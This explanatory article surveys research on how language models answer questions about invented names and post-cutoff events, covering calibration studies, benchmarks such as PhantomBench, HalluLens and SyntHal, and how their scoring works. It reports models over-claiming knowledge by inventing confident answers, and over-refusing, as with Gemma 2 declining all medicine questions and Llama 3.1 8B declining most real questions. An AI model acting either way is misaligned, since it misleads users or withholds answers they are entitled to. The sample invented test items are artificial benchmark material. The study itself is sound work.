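# How language models answer questions about things they cannot know: invented names, events after training, and false claims of knowledge

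## What it means for a language model to report what it knows

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions by producing text one word or word fragment at a time. Some questions are about things a model cannot know, such as a drug that a tester made up or an election held the month after the model's training ended. The honest reply is some form of "I don't know", but models often give confident, detailed and false answers instead. Models also sometimes deny knowing facts that they can state correctly.

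Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until the model predicts the next word of its training text well. Facts that appear often in the text leave a trace in the weights. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can produce from the weights alone, without searching the web or reading a document. Here, "knowing" a fact means only that the model gives it correctly whenever someone asks. The training text stops at some date, which developers usually publish as the stated cutoff, but the model's knowledge can end at a different point.

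Suppose that the training text of one model ends in early 2026, and that in December 2026 someone asks it four questions with web search switched off:

- What is Roger Federer's birthplace?
- What is Konstantinos Akratopoulos's birthplace?
- What is Lukas Wenderhalm's birthplace?
- Who won the men's singles final at the 2026 US Open?

Federer is one of the most famous tennis players in history, and many pages give his birthplace, Basel. Akratopoulos was a Greek who played tennis at the 1896 Olympics, and very few pages mention him. Wenderhalm is an invented player with a name that sounds Austrian or German. The US Open final took place in September, months after the training text ends.

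The honest reply about Federer's birthplace is Basel, and "I don't know" would be a mistake. If the model has learned Akratopoulos's birthplace, it should give it. If it has learned only that he played in 1896, it should say only that. For Wenderhalm, the model should reply that it knows of no such player and that he may not exist. It should not deny his existence, because many real players have left just as little trace in the training text. For the final, it should reply that the match falls after its training, which requires some idea of where its knowledge ends. It may add who won the year before if it labels the result as the previous year's.

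The four questions look alike because each calls for one short fact about a player or match that it assumes exists. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), a collection of more than 60,000 invented terms and names, separates such attribute questions from existence questions, which are about whether a thing exists. The answers look alike too. The name of a central European town is a likely continuation of "Wenderhalm's birthplace is" whether or not Wenderhalm exists. A reader who knows nothing about tennis cannot tell from "Basel" and "Graz" which answer the model learned and which it made up.

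This is why a fluent answer is also an implicit claim to know. When someone names a birthplace without hedging, listeners assume the speaker knows it, and people read a model's plain statements the same way. A model's self-knowledge reports therefore include answers given as if it knew, as well as sentences such as "I'm not sure". The alternative to answering is abstention, a reply that declines to answer, admits ignorance or warns that the thing may not exist. Falsely claiming to know is over-claiming, and falsely denying knowledge is under-claiming. As Jung and Gonen point out, any information about an invented thing is a hallucination by definition. Any birthplace given for Wenderhalm is therefore wrong, whereas somebody has to check the one given for Akratopoulos.

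### Knowing, recognising, judging and saying

A model may do four things separately that people easily confuse. It may know the fact, which a tester can check by asking for it several times. It may recognise the name. For example, a model might have seen "Akratopoulos" in lists of Olympic entrants but have no information about where he came from, and this kind of recognition leaves signals inside the model that researchers can measure. It may also estimate whether its answer would be right. Finally, it may say in its reply that it can answer.

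Each can fail while the others work. A model that treats recognising a name as knowing about the person will invent a birthplace for Akratopoulos. A model could also estimate its own ignorance well internally and still answer "Graz", because nothing connects the estimate to the reply. A model that is too cautious may say "I don't know" when asked about Federer.

Research on the judging step largely starts from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They worked mainly with models of up to 52 billion weights that had been trained only to continue text, not to act as assistants. In one set of tests, the model proposed an answer and then labeled it true or false. When the prompt included a few worked examples, the probability the model gave to "true" was a fair guide to whether the answer was right.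 Without examples, the probabilities were mostly near 50%.

In a smaller experiment that came closer to testing abstention, the team replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". Accuracy dropped considerably. The models tended to pick a concrete answer rather than reject all the answers on offer, and even the largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely.

### Training a model to predict its own success

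The main experiment asked for a judgement before the model had written any answer. For each question in TriviaQA, a large set of quiz questions, Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers from the model and marked each one right or wrong. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They then added a small extra output to the model, a value head, which gives a single probability at the end of the question, and trained the model and the head together on these labels. If *k* of the 30 answers are right and the head gives probability *p*, the training minimises

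−(*k*/30) log *p* − (1 − *k*/30) log(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *p* equals *k*/30. The head thus learns to forecast how often the model will get the question right. The team called the forecast P(IK), for the probability that "I know".

This worked well on new trivia questions. The scores were well calibrated, meaning that the model correctly answered about 70% of the questions with scores near 70%. They also separated questions the model could answer from ones it could not. This separation is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen question the model could answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one it could not. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. The next table gives the largest model's AUROC after training on trivia alone and after training on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python together.

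| Kind of question | Trained on trivia alone | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

What the model learned from trivia transferred very well to arithmetic, perhaps because long numbers make a hard sum easy to spot, but only slightly to story completion. Calibration worsened more than separation did. The scores were mostly too low on unfamiliar kinds of question, and they were low for all of the story completion questions. Neither column's training included the word problems, and on these the broader training made the model overconfident instead of underconfident.

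P(IK) did change sensibly when the prompt included new information. It was 18% for a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. It rose to 78% when the question followed a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the P(IK) training had included no such articles.

P(IK) forecasts whether a model will answer correctly, but a model can be right by luck, so a high P(IK) doesn't necessarily show self-knowledge. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to the researcher Owain Evans, a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four if it picks at random. Luck can also play a part in the US Open final question, since naming the favourite will sometimes be correct.

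The team noted that a head that had merely learned which quiz questions are hard for everybody would also score well. To test for this, they compared two models of equal size, A and B, trained on different text. On the questions only A got right, A's average confidence that it knew the answer was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On those only B got right, B's was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. Confidence therefore depends partly on the particular model, but the gap is only about six points, and most of the confidence score seems to track general difficulty. That would hardly matter for Wenderhalm, whom no model knows, but it matters a great deal for Akratopoulos, whom one model may know and another not, and for any match that falls between two models' cutoffs.

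The experiment also did not address the model's replies. P(IK) is a number from an added component, and a user would never see it. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) points out that Kadavath and colleagues' work did not teach models to refuse questions they could not answer. The quiz questions all had answers, so the model was never trained on a question without one, such as a question about a Wenderhalm.

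A model's judgement of what it knows can get worse when it learns new facts. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, taught new facts to seven openly available models. They asked each model whether it could answer a question correctly, took the probability of "yes" against "no" as its score, and compared that score with whether its answer was right. Accuracy rose in all seven models, but the AUROC of the judgement fell in six. In the worst case, a model of 3 billion weights, accuracy rose from 39% to 51% while AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.519, barely above chance. When the team trained the judgement again after the new facts, AUROC recovered to 0.790 and nearly all of the gain in accuracy remained. Knowing more and judging well what one knows are evidently separate abilities, at least in models of this size.

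### Questions that nobody can answer

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) built SelfAware, an early benchmark that looks at what models say when asked 1,032 unanswerable questions and 2,337 answerable ones. They gathered the unanswerable questions from sites such as Quora and kept only those that three annotators all agreed had no answer. Some concern matters without scientific consensus, some are philosophical or purely a matter of taste, and others ask about the future, such as what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050. A program compared each reply with a set of sentences that express uncertainty and counted a close match as an admission of not knowing.

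The team measured performance with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of uncertain replies that went to unanswerable questions) and recall (the share of unanswerable questions that got an uncertain reply). GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, scored 75.47%, and people scored 84.93%. The size of this gap is uncertain because the human score comes from two volunteers with 100 questions each, and GPT-4's score also comes from a sample of 100 questions.

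A bigger problem is that nobody can answer SelfAware's unanswerable questions, and their wording often makes this obvious. A model can learn to hedge about the meaning of life and still supply a birthplace for Wenderhalm. The scoring also doesn't account for what each model knows. GPT-4 answered only 42.64% of the answerable questions correctly, yet an honest "I don't know" to any it got wrong would have lowered its score. *Abstain-R1* (2026) still uses the benchmark, but reports only the share of SelfAware's unanswerable questions that a model refuses, so a model that refused every question would get full marks.

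### How people judge what they know

Psychologists have studied the same judgement in people since the 1960s. They call it the "feeling of knowing", the sense that an answer is in memory even though one can't recall it. One theory held that people have an internal monitor that detects whether the answer is in memory without retrieving it. In *How Do We Know That We Know?*, Koriat (1993) argued that people infer whether they know the answer from whatever comes to mind while they search for it.

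In Koriat's first experiment, 30 students saw strings of four consonants for one second each. After a distracting task, they reported the letters they remembered, rated their chance of picking out the string from eight candidates, and then tried. Average ratings rose from 17.9 out of 100 when they recalled no letters to 87.6 when they recalled four. When Koriat held the number of correct letters constant, wrong letters also raised the ratings, even though they went with worse performance on the test. The ratings were still good predictors overall, because 88.8% of the letters people reported were correct. On this account, the feeling of knowing works because what people remember is usually correct, and it should fail when a question brings plausible but false material to mind.

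Later work fits that picture. In *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) proposed that the feeling of knowing depends first on how familiar the question's words are, and that what a person can retrieve adds to the feeling only if the words are familiar enough. In *Illusory Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, Schwartz (1998) found that even questions with no correct answer could make people feel that a word was about to come to them.

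People also claim to know invented things. Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003), in *The Over-Claiming Technique*, gave students a list of 150 names, events and terms and asked how familiar each was. Thirty were invented, including "cholarine", which may remind people of chlorine. In one group of 137 students, the average student claimed at least some familiarity with 44% of the real items and 25% of the invented ones. In a further study, a warning that some items did not exist reduced over-claiming. Paulhus and colleagues separately scored how well a person tells real items from invented ones and how readily the person claims to recognise anything. The distinction applies to models too, since a model that denies knowing any name will never claim to know the invented Wenderhalm but will also fail to answer questions about Federer.

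Psychologists disagree about what over-claiming reveals. Paulhus and colleagues linked it to narcissism and concluded that habitual over-claimers believe their own claims. In *Does the Over-Claiming Questionnaire measure over-claiming?*, Ludeke and Makransky studied 704 adults and found minimal support for using the questionnaire to detect people who misrepresent themselves.

People and models both sometimes claim to know things that do not exist, but this similarity in behaviour is not evidence that the same process produces the claims, and vanity hardly explains a model's answer. Fu and colleagues, who took the phrase "feeling of knowing" from Koriat, state that their training method neither reproduces nor confirms the process he described in people.

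## How questions about things that do not exist are built and scored

To measure over-claiming, a tester needs names that look real but refer to nothing, and a rule for scoring models' replies about them. For PhantomBench, Jung and Gonen made such names by cutting up real ones and recombining the pieces. They automated nearly all of this work, and the collection holds 62,411 terms and names. They tested 23 models, six of them on the whole collection.

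### Building an invented term

The raw material is 17 lists of real things, among them medical and legal vocabulary, glossaries of science, and the names of festivals, elections and accidents. Suppose that the medical list contains "gastroscopy", "hematocrit" and "venous thrombosis". The program could turn them into test questions as follows:

1. It cuts each word at the longest prefix or suffix it recognises, which gives gastro + scopy and hemato + crit.
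2. It joins the start of one word to the end of the other, which gives "gastrocrit".
3. It replaces half of the words in a real term, so that "venous thrombosis" becomes "gastrocrit thrombosis".
4. It searches for the result in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents with more than 2.6 trillion tokens (words or word fragments). It tries four ways of capitalising the term and drops the term if it finds even one match.
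5. It puts the surviving terms into question templates. Some are existence questions. Others are attribute questions, such as what gastrocrit thrombosis means, when it first emerged or where it was discovered.

The search is necessary because recombination often recreates something real. For example, joining the start of "nephrology" to the end of "gastroscopy" gives "nephroscopy", a real kidney examination. The program made 109,573 candidates and dropped 31,001, or 28%. Of the dropped candidates, 5,549 appeared in Dolma more than a thousand times. Jung and Gonen then removed some of the names that reused the same pattern too often.

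The program builds names of events, creative works and places differently. It collects two- and three-word sequences that recur in a list, such as "Battle for", and attaches rarer words from the same list, such as "Wagner". The results range from the believable "Battle for Wagner" to the odd "Conference on Technology Asia-Pacific Digital". Two fluent English speakers rated a sample of the inventions alongside rare real items. They found the invented terms about as specific as the real ones, but rated the invented names 2.64 out of 5 for specificity, against 3.62 for rare real names. A model might therefore reject some of these names just because they read oddly, which would be weak evidence that it knows the limits of its knowledge.

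### Other ways to invent a name

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) invented names in two ways for *HalluLens*. They swapped words between real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, then checked the results against the databases that the real names came from. This produced species names such as "Penapis lusitanica". They also asked language models to brainstorm names for businesses, historical events and product brands, and kept only those that a web search did not find.

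A drawback of brainstorming is that the results depend on which model invented the names. Mistral Nemo, for instance, treated names as real least often when it had invented them itself, but it still did so for about 75% of them. Bang and colleagues therefore had two models propose names and a third combine them, and they rotated these roles among models from three companies.

GPT-4o described 66% of the recombined names as if they were real, but only 19% of the brainstormed ones. A hallucination rate therefore depends partly on the test, and it makes little sense to compare the rates of models tested on different collections.

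PhantomBench leaves out people to avoid privacy problems, so it would not include Lukas Wenderhalm. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) invented people as well as companies, stars and superheroes. To compare different kinds of fact, such as someone's father and a star's constellation, they needed tight control over the names. ChatGPT wrote lists of name parts, and the team removed malformed entries and obvious references to real things by hand. They then froze the lists and combined the parts by a fixed rule, such as first name plus last name. Their collection, SyntHal, has 200 questions for each of 15 kinds of fact.

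Programming allows a stricter check because public registries list the available software packages. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, wrote 270 impossible requests by hand. Many name a package that nobody has published, such as "serde_ultra" for the language Rust, while others ask for something mathematically impossible. To mark each reply, the judge receives a short note on why no correct solution exists.

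### Marking the replies

Tens of thousands of free-form replies are too many for people to read, so all of these teams used another language model as a judge. In PhantomBench the judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash. It sees the term, the question and the reply, and decides whether the reply abstains. Besides admissions of ignorance and doubts about the question, abstaining here includes asking for more context and answering a revised question instead. The hallucination rate on *N* replies about invented things is then

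HR = (1/*N*) × Σ 1[reply *i* does not abstain],

where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. If 300 of 1,000 replies fail to abstain, the rate is 30%. Lu and colleagues use the same ratio, written as hallucinations divided by hallucinations plus refusals. Bang and colleagues call theirs the false acceptance rate, and their judge decides whether the model "believes" that the thing exists.

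The formulas are nearly identical, but the marking rules differ. Suppose a model replies, "I'm not certain, but Lukas Wenderhalm may have been born in Graz." Under SyntHal's rules this is a hallucination, because any specific guess counts as one however much the model hedges. PhantomBench's judge could mark it as an abstention if it found the doubt sufficient. Dasu and colleagues are strict in the same way as Lu and colleagues, and count it as a hallucination when a model warns that a package may not exist but still writes code for it.

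Teams also disagree about how to score replies that end without an answer. Reasoning models write out long working first and sometimes reach the length limit before they answer. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, finished only about a quarter of its replies to questions about where invented terms came from. Jung and Gonen calculate its rate from the finished replies alone, whereas Dasu and colleagues count a reply with no answer as a kind of hallucination.

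### Why the test needs real items too

As with SelfAware's unanswerable questions, a model can get a perfect score on invented names by refusing every question. The next table shows four imaginary models, each asked 100 questions about invented things and 100 about well-known real ones. The last column is the model's abstention rate on invented things minus its abstention rate on real ones.

| Imaginary model | Hallucination rate, invented items | Declines, real items | Gap |
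|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Answers everything | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Refuses half at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Usually tells them apart | 10% | 5% | 85 |

By the gap, the model that refuses everything is no better than a coin at telling real from invented.

Something close to the first row has happened in practice. Two of Google's Gemma 2 models refused to discuss any medicine, so Bang and colleagues recorded a 0% false acceptance rate for them on invented medicines. The same models accepted 88% and 90% of invented bacteria.

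HalluLens also includes short questions about real things, with answers from Wikipedia. The next table compares its two results for six models from 2024, with the gap calculated as before.

| Model | Accepts invented things | Declines real questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.9% | 56.8% | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2% | 83.1% | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 29.6% | 15.9% | 54 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 36.9% | 56.7% | 6 |
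| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 4.1% | 54 |
| Mistral Nemo | 83.5% | 1.1% | 15 |

The order changes completely. Llama 3.1 8B appears to do very well on questions about invented things, but it declines questions about real things almost as often. GPT-4o accepts many more invented things as real, yet it is far better at distinguishing invented things from real ones.

The gaps are only rough, because the real questions differ in kind from the invented ones and some of the real ones are obscure. Bang and colleagues count every refusal of a real question as false, on the grounds that Wikipedia is in the training text. But a model can be trained on a page and retain nothing from it. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 9% of the real questions correctly, so it may have lacked the answers to many of the questions it refused.

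A closer match between the two sets makes the comparison fairer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, put invented and real animals, foods, countries and medicines into the same question templates, with about 2,000 questions of each sort. Uluoglakci and Temizel (2024), in *HypoTermQA*, mixed invented and real terms and marked a reply as a hallucination if it denied that a real term exists. Dasu and colleagues made 91 of their impossible requests solvable with as small a change as possible, such as swapping an invented package for a real one. Across 17 models, only one of the 1,547 replies to these solvable requests was a wrongful refusal. The models refused just 31% of the impossible requests, so in programming, at least, they could have been much more cautious.

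For PhantomBench, Jung and Gonen compared the invented items with real ones that appear at least 500 times in Dolma. Many models abstained much more often on the invented items. But the three best abstainers, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to decline more often on common real concepts, so part of their success seems to come from declining more often in general. The HalluLens figures for Llama 3.1 8B are consistent with this.

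However, a model can be right to refuse a question about a real item. Templates about dates and places fit some concepts badly. For example, the question of where a branch of chemistry was discovered may have no good answer. When models declined to answer questions about common concepts, they often accepted that the concept existed and objected only to the attribute the question asked about. A fair control needs both a real subject and a question that has an answer.

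Some accuracy scores don't show how often a model refused to answer. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to stay within its knowledge, then asked it for 500 short biographies of real people. It refused 252 times, and 56.2% of the claims in its other replies were correct. It still scored 76.4 on FActScore, a common measure of accuracy, because the version they used treats a refusal as fully correct. Becker and colleagues warn that the higher score reflects a more conservative model, not better facts at equal coverage.

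### Checking that the thing does not exist

Finding no match in a corpus doesn't prove that a term refers to nothing. Dolma's text ends in 2023, so it can't contain anything named later, and even trillions of tokens leave out a great deal. To check for real terms, Jung and Gonen had Gemini 2.5 Flash search the web for 2,260 of their invented terms. It flagged 104 (4.6%) as existing. Excluding those and another 150 for which the check failed changed the hallucination rates by 0.34 percentage points on average and 1.12 at most.

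They also checked whether each invention was just a respelling of something real. A model suggested variants with the same meaning, and for 156 of the 2,260 items (6.9%) at least one variant appeared in Dolma. This count is too high, since about a third of the flagged items they inspected were different concepts. Dropping all 156 again changed the rates very little.

These checks make it unlikely that real terms hidden among the invented ones explain the main results. They don't resolve how to treat phrases that make sense but aren't established terms. One PhantomBench item is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug that can cause skin reactions, and dermatitis is skin inflammation, so a doctor could easily guess the phrase's meaning. A model that gives this meaning has arguably read the phrase correctly, but the formula counts a confident explanation as a hallucination. "Gastrocrit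 thrombosis" is a better test because readers can't work out a meaning from its parts.

For SyntHal, Lu and colleagues searched Wikipedia and its companion database, Wikidata, for every name. They found no match for the names in 2,995 of the 3,000 questions. The other five questions were all about superheroes, such as Captain Lake. For people, this check can only rule out famous ones. SyntHal's invented people include Emily Brown, whose name many living women share. A model should still abstain when asked about her father, but because the question doesn't identify anyone, which is a different reason from the one for Wenderhalm.

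A term can also appear in a corpus without referring to anything. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless phrase that has spread through scientific papers. According to Retraction Watch (2025), the software engineer Alexander Magazinov suggested that it arose when software misread a two-column article from 1959. Researchers writing for ADM+S, an Australian research centre, found evidence that it had also entered the training text of language models. PhantomBench's search would discard such a phrase, but the benchmark would lose only one item.

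### When invented names become known

Publishing an invented name can spoil it for later tests. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that researchers put information about a fake disease online and chatbots then described it as real. A model that learned about the disease from its training text is repeating a source, which is a different failure from making something up. Bang and colleagues would not call it a hallucination, because they define hallucination by whether an answer is consistent with the training text, not by whether it is true.

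Exposure to test items in training can also make a model look better than it is. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) reports that GPT scored perfectly on its first two attempts at the psychologists' over-claiming questionnaire, and the study dropped the measure. The questionnaire had been in print for about twenty years, so GPT may have learned which items were fake.

Package names carry an extra risk because an invented one, such as "serde_ultra", can later become real. Anyone can register a package name, and attackers do register names that models tend to invent, so a tester has to check the registry again at every run.

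The usual remedy is to make new names. Bang and colleagues generate a fresh set for each evaluation and average the results of three runs, which differed little. Jung and Gonen's program can produce new items from any list of real terms. SyntHal's questions are fixed, which makes experiments easy to repeat exactly, but they will become less reliable as newer models train on text that includes them.

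### Replies that are hard to mark

Sometimes a model answers about a similar real thing without mentioning the switch. Asked about a "constantflow element", it may describe a "constant flow element", which only restores the missing space. If the corrected form is a real term, the error is in the benchmark. But a model may also answer a question about "deathinducing excitation" by describing the death-inducing signaling complex, a real group of proteins involved in cell death. The description may be accurate, but the user is likely to take it as an answer about the original phrase.

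To measure the respellings, Jung and Gonen searched the replies marked as hallucinations in which the original name never appeared. They found 327 that used a nearly identical name that occurs in Dolma. Treating all 327 as abstentions would lower the hallucination rate by only 0.45 points on average. Even that reduction is too large, because the new name meant something else in 20 of the 50 cases they inspected. They have no reliable count of switches to less similar names.

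The judges make mistakes too, though apparently not many. Jung and Gonen had four people label 120 replies and found that the judge agreed with any three of them at least as well as the fourth did. Bang and colleagues found that their judge matched people on 94.77% of 440 replies, and Lu and colleagues found no disagreements in 200. The judge that Dasu and colleagues used matched human labels on 130 of 138 replies.

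A judge can make systematic errors even when agreement on a sample is high. Dasu and colleagues noticed that their judge often marked an empty reply as a refusal when the accompanying note described the task as impossible. A model that had run out of space was therefore scored as cautious. They added a fixed rule to catch these cases, which affected 33 of 6,137 replies.

A reply marked correct for abstaining can also contain false claims. Asked where the invented "Delta Air train crash" took place, Qwen 3 8B replied that there seemed to be no well-documented event of that name, then offered a story about a derailment near Atlanta's airport. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining replies and found specific claims about related things in 23 of them. They checked those claims on the web and found that 11 of the 23 replies contained something false or non-existent, though all 11 count as successes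 in the hallucination rate.

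## Which names, wordings and facts lead models to invent an answer

Models differ in how often they invent answers. Across PhantomBench, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, hallucinated in 7.3% of its replies about invented things, while Google's Gemma 3 12B did so in 73.3%. A single model's rate also varies with the wording of the question, the name in it and the kind of fact requested.

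### Questions that take the thing for granted

In linguistics, a presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. "Lukas Wenderhalm was born in Graz" and "Lukas Wenderhalm was not born in Graz" both presuppose that Wenderhalm exists, since the second denies only his birthplace. According to *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025), the expressions that trigger presuppositions include definite descriptions, such as "the birthplace of Wenderhalm", and factive verbs, such as "regret". If a question has a false presupposition, a good reply points this out instead of answering the question.

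Existence questions don't require this, and models do better on them. On average, the six models that Jung and Gonen ran on the whole collection affirmed that the invented thing exists in 16.2% of replies to existence questions. The average hallucination rate was 22.0% for questions about dates, 28.7% for places and 33.4% for meanings. The next table gives the rates for some of the models on a subset of 1,060 invented medical, scientific and legal terms.

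| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (medium effort, finished replies only) | 2.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3% | 33.2% | 12.5% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |

At these rates, Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest model in the test, affirmed that 67 terms existed and explained the meaning of 441. It therefore explained at least 374 terms, more than a third of the total, that it did not accept as real on another occasion.

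In those two replies, the model contradicts itself about whether it knows the term. It can doubt an invented term when asked whether the term exists, but it often doesn't when the question assumes that it does. A tester who asked only whether terms exist would conclude that Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely accepts invented ones. But people seldom ask that, and someone who finds an unfamiliar term in a medical letter, for example, asks what it means.

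The low rates on existence questions may also make models seem better at recognising invented terms than they are. Asking whether a term is real hints that it may not be, and a model that always answered "no" would score 0%.

Presupposition can't be the whole explanation, because a question about a date presupposes existence as much as a question about a meaning does. Llama 3.1 8B affirmed the existence of 14.3% of the terms but gave a date for only 0.9%. Gemma 3 also accounts for much of the gap in the six-model averages. Without it, the averages are 10.2% for existence, 11.1% for dates, 17.7% for places and 22.8% for meanings.

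How easily a model can produce an acceptable answer also seems to matter. Jung and Gonen found high hallucination rates for questions about a term's origin as a word, its uses and its relation to other terms. They suggest that these questions, like those about meaning, allow a wider range of plausible answers than questions about dates and places. A model can also work out some meanings from the parts of a term, as with "levamisole dermatitis". Even one of the place questions, which asks where people commonly use the term, can be answered easily by naming a field such as dermatology. Some of the hallucinations in these columns are therefore educated guesses that the model stated too firmly.

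Ordinary questions are full of true presuppositions, which do little harm. Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, studied 369,837 questions, mostly from quiz, exam and reading tests, to find which features of wording go with wrong answers. They had GPT-4o answer six paraphrases of each question, then sorted the questions into three risk groups by how many answers were wrong. A presupposition was associated with only 1.06 times the odds of a question falling into a riskier group, compared with 2.38 times for vague wording and about a third for being answerable. These are correlations, and few of the questions concern invented things, but the results suggest that a model can't use the presence of a presupposition as a warning sign and has to work out whether the presupposition is true.

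*Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) describes a check that uses one prompt to have a model list a question's presuppositions and another to have it mark each as true or false. According to the paper's subtitle, weak checking degrades question answering in general. For example, if the check wrongly marked a real player as nonexistent, the model would fail a question it could otherwise have answered.

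Models also fail to use what they know when the question concerns real people. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote short biographies that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. One illustration describes a physicist who could be Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein, then adds that he did not formulate special relativity. When models had to reply with just a name, between 2.5% and 37.2% of answers named the wrong scientist, depending on the model and its settings. Models made many of these errors even though they answered separate questions about the relevant facts correctly. This result makes the contradiction in PhantomBench less surprising.

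### Instructions that come with the question

The instructions around a question can have a larger effect than the question itself. In the main SyntHal experiment, Lu and colleagues used a system prompt (a standing instruction that a model receives before the user's question) to tell the model to answer with a single short phrase. They then repeated the experiment without a system prompt, and again with one instructing the model to answer only if it knew and otherwise to reply "I don't know".

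| Model | Short phrase required | No system prompt | Told to admit ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 63.5% | 37.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.0% | 26.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87.1% | 27.2% | 0% |

Many commercial products require short answers, which leave little room to express doubt. The instruction in the last column seems to prevent invented answers, but this comparison covers only invented subjects, so we can't tell from it how much real knowledge the instruction suppresses.

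### Names that look real

Invented names that look more convincing draw slightly more invented answers. For each invented item, Jung and Gonen counted the hallucinations in 28 replies, one from each of seven open models to each of four kinds of question. They correlated this count with several measures of how natural the name looks. The correlations compare rankings, so a value of 1 would mean that names ranked higher for naturalness always drew more hallucinations, and 0 would mean no tendency either way.

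Invented names tended to draw more hallucinations when a language model assigned them a higher probability (correlation 0.19) and when they more closely resembled the real names they came from (0.21). They tended to draw fewer when their least expected step from one word to the next was more surprising (−0.20). Each correlation had the same sign in all seven models, but each measure accounts for only about 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation in the rankings.

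The differences between whole categories of names are larger. The published rates of the six core models average 47.0% for questions about the meaning of invented disease names, such as "hemophilia lymphoma", and 22.1% for a list of medical coinages that includes "Clutterine" and "Convulorrhea". This is probably because a model can assemble a definition of "hemophilia lymphoma" from two real words but has almost nothing to build on with "Clutterine", though the lists differ in other ways too.

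Münch, Safaei and colleagues, in *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, a project hosted by the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research in Germany, varied realism deliberately. Their test has 200 invented names of microbes in four sets of 50:

- two English words, such as "Blue Apple";
- two Latin words, such as "Corpus magnum";
- a real genus with an invented species, such as "Escherichia phantasmus";
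- an invented genus with a real species name, such as "Pseudobacterium coli".

The models only had to rate their knowledge of each microbe as limited, intermediate or extensive, though two of the three versions of the question also let them answer that they had no information. Among the 57 models, the best claimed intermediate or extensive knowledge on at most 0.5% of prompts and the worst on about 65%. If claims of limited knowledge are also counted, the range is roughly 0.5% to 92%.

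That wider range is hard to interpret. In the version without a "no information" option, "limited" is the most modest answer available, and a model that knows a lot about *Escherichia* could fairly claim limited knowledge of any supposed member of the genus. The ranges also pool all four sets, so they show how much models differ but not how much realism matters. Rating one's own knowledge is also a different behaviour from inventing a fact, and given the results for existence and meaning questions, a model that rates its knowledge as nil might still describe the microbe's shape.

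### Facts that are easy to guess

Models invent answers more often for some kinds of fact than for others, even when the name is equally unknown. Lu and colleagues propose that the difference comes from how models represent relations, the kinds of fact that link a subject to an answer, such as a star to its constellation.

Inside a model, every name corresponds to a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. A relation is linear to the extent that one simple formula turns the vector of any subject into the vector of its answer. The formula is an affine map,

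ô = *W***s** + **b**,

where **s** is the subject's vector and ô the predicted vector of the answer. The table of numbers *W* stretches and rotates **s**, and the vector **b** shifts the result. Crucially, *W* and **b** are the same for every star. A model would then have something like a general rule for getting from stars to constellations, in addition to whatever it has learned about each star.

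To measure linearity, Lu and colleagues took real pairs, such as actual stars and their constellations. They fitted *W* and **b** on three quarters of the pairs and tested the map on the rest. Their score uses the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If **o** is the true answer's vector, the score is the average over the test pairs of

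cos(ô, **o**) − cos(**s**, **o**).

The subtraction removes any similarity the vectors had before the map was applied. For example, if the vectors of stars and their constellations had an average cosine of 0.03 and the map raised it to 0.95, the score would be 0.92. Lu and colleagues call this score the cosine improvement, and they report 0.92 for constellations and 0.62 for the chief executives of companies.

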